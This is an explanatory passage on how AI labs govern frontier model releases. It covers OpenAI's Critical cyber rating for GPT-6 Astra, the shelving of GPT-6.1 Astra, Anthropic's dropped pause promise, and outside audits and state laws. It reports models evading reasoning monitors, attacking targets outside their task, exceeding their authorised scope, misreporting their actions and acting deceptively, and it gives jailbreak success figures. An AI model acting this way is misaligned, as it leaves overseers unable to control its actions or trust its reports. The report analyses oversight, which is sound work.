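| Can veto | Board; its Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt a release | Board and Trust, when the decision rests partly on marginal risk (version 3.0) |
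| Must be told | The committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports | Board and Trust (version 2.2); the Trust receives regular briefings (version 3.2) |
| Changes the rules | Chief executive, after the advisory group's review | Board, after consulting the Trust |

The largest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is in who can change the thresholds. OpenAI's chief executive can change the thresholds he applies unless the board intervenes, whereas Anthropic's chief executive needs the board's approval. The Trust's position is less secure than it looks. Anthropic stated in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the Trust's consent.

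### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company then began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, including uses outside training and testing.

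Further tests removed the doubt when Astra found unknown flaws in a web browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating and declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first announcement.

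It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and paused some training, partly because of the Hugging Face attack, but smaller-scale work continued. It also described the two dangers the safeguards had to cover, customers misusing the model and the model acting without authorisation.

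In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first announcement about Astra, still described the revision as a plan, and OpenAI appears not to have published a revised version by December. The 2025 version gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High models. Outsiders could therefore read what OpenAI had done to protect Astra, but had no published Critical standard to compare it with.

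The Critical rating did affect who could use the model's most dangerous skills. The standard version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a program to show that an attack works, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers received wider access first. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). In November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. It said more would follow within weeks (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

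### Were Astra's safeguards sufficient?

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose an attacker tries five different jailbreaks and each has the same independent chance of failing. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.915⁵ = 36%

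For Sol, it would be 93%. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. OpenAI also screens requests with separate software and watches for suspicious accounts, so whether the safeguards were enough depends on how much those measures catch.

OpenAI's evidence on unauthorised actions was encouraging. OpenAI gave both models, Sol and Astra, a test based on the Hugging Face attack, without the usual safeguards. Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

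The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result when it simulated *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other organisations install. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results could be right, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's would have had too favourable a view of Astra. The institute reported its result on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

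Monitoring of the model's written reasoning had also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

This finding comes close to another of OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet legal requirements, sorts models into tiers by the risk that people lose control of them. One sign of the second tier is that a model can "reliably" evade detection, and OpenAI found that Astra could "sometimes" do so. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and has not published a percentage that separates "sometimes" from "reliably", so the staff who interpret the test have to choose one.

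### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished standard

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October.

In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its authorised scope without checking with the user, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

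These faults make each other worse. A user can correct an agent that exceeds its scope and reports it, but may never find out if the agent gives a false account of what it did.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to balance that persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised actions. The retailer would face the same trade-off with its refund agent. An agent that keeps looking for a way to pay a customer closes more complaints, but it is also more likely to try an account it has no permission to use.

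Jain explained the decision publicly, but OpenAI does not appear to have said who made it. Under the framework, Altman or someone he had designated was supposed to make it after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. It is also unclear whether the board's committee took part.

GPT-6 Astra had crossed a published threshold and gone on sale. The reported reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra involved no such threshold. The newer model performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that OpenAI did not say which ones. OpenAI gave up a major launch a day before its annual developer conference, which suggests that its internal standard constrained the decision. In mid-November it was still holding the model back. But if it later releases a similar model, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model has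 improved or OpenAI has lowered the standard.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, replaced that approach (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports estimating the risk from all its released models.

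Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful company paused alone, development would continue at a pace set by the least careful developers, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic also wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company will find it hard to keep a promise to stop at a threshold if it can't tell whether its model has crossed it.

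GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, sees some value in the new risk reports because Anthropic can use them to warn that the danger from the whole industry is unacceptably high, even while continuing to develop its own models.

The case against the change is that a promise to pause matters most when competition is close. A company that stops for a month is more likely to lose customers and staff if its rivals are close behind. Anthropic's exception therefore removes the promise when the company would be most tempted to break it.

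Looking only at marginal risk can also hide how much danger several companies create together. Suppose each of five developers adds a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe. Each can correctly say that its share is small compared with the 0.8% from the other four, so none has a reason to stop, even though together they have created a risk of about 1%.

OpenAI's framework also has an exception for when a competitor releases a risky model, but with more conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. But OpenAI's chief executive decides whether those conditions are met, while Anthropic needs its board and the Trust to agree.

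In the eight months after the AI policy publication Transformer covered Anthropic's change, OpenAI paused some of its training twice, both times after a security breach. The article's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was therefore premature. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Any company can do that, so the clarification does not replace the commitment Anthropic removed.

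### What is a threshold worth if the company can rewrite it?

Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Some changes strengthened outside oversight, for example by giving the Trust new power over reviews. Others redefined thresholds, including the one for new chemical and biological weapons. When a company learns more about a danger, it should correct any threshold that no longer measures that danger.

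In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to cover certain insiders, such as employees with sophisticated technical skills who try to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been right. But because the company changed the requirement just before having to meet it, its compliance didn't show how well it would have met the earlier version.

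A threshold still has some value even if it can be rewritten. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most revisions, so outsiders can see what it has loosened and ask why. An employee who objects to a release can point to a written rule, which Zillow's pricing analyst could not do when he complained about the overlays.

Companies could also limit how they rewrite their rules. They could require board approval for any change that loosens a threshold and keep applying the older rule to models already in testing, while letting stricter rules take effect immediately. Claude Opus 4 would then have had to meet the broader security standard before release. In an emergency, the board could let the looser rule apply to a model in testing, but it would have to record its reasons.

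### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Of these commitments, only the board committee directly concerns directors. OpenAI already had such a committee, so the accord may change more at companies that did not. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. It therefore gives the government no means to penalise a company whose committee seldom meets or never sees the auditor's findings.

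### Assessors inside OpenAI

In November OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on their work, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

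Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

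Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

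Von Arx's objection is serious because employees' knowledge would have been crucial in several of the earlier cases. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before regulators did. An assessor limited to the company's test data and approved interviewees could have missed it.

Under the programme as announced, the assessors report on OpenAI's models and safeguards but do not approve releases. The programme also places no duty on directors. OpenAI could make it more useful by sending the findings to the Safety and Security Committee before each major release, while the committee can still act on them.

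### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must describe their internal governance, report serious incidents, and publish any important change to the framework within 30 days, with their reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

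The law therefore gives legal force to a company's own rules, but only until the company rewrites them. Which document the company submits also matters. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law, and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which can go beyond legal requirements. A promise that appears only in the *Preparedness Framework* may be harder to enforce.

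The legal document covers smaller disasters, because its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It leaves the *Preparedness Framework* to detail who approves a release.

California does not require a named director or officer to certify the framework. OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC. It assigns responsibility for the EU's code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited and gives that company's directors oversight of systemic risk.

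New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subjects. Both laws place these duties on the company, not on individual directors.

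| Outside check | What it asks of directors or officers | How it can be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A board committee | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Nothing | Assessors can publish their findings, within limits |
| California's law | No personal certificate; the company describes its internal governance | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
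| New York's law, from January 2027 | Duties fall on the developer | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

The state laws could still affect directors indirectly, through Delaware's duty of oversight. If a board never asked whether its company was following the framework it had published in California, stockholders would have a stronger claim than if the company had ignored a voluntary accord.

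In November California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth ahead of safety. The allegations are unproven, but a court could require OpenAI to disclose who approved particular tests and releases.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Around 1 December, OpenAI called on leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. It argued that common rules would keep careful companies from falling behind competitors that take more risks. This would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause, if the other developers joined and somebody could check their evidence.

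OpenAI suggested that the first test should be whether people can monitor a model's behaviour well enough. The developers would need to agree on a minimum, as OpenAI's own experience shows. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, but OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient. With a shared minimum and an outside assessor, OpenAI's chief executive would no longer be the only person deciding how much harder to monitor a new model can be.
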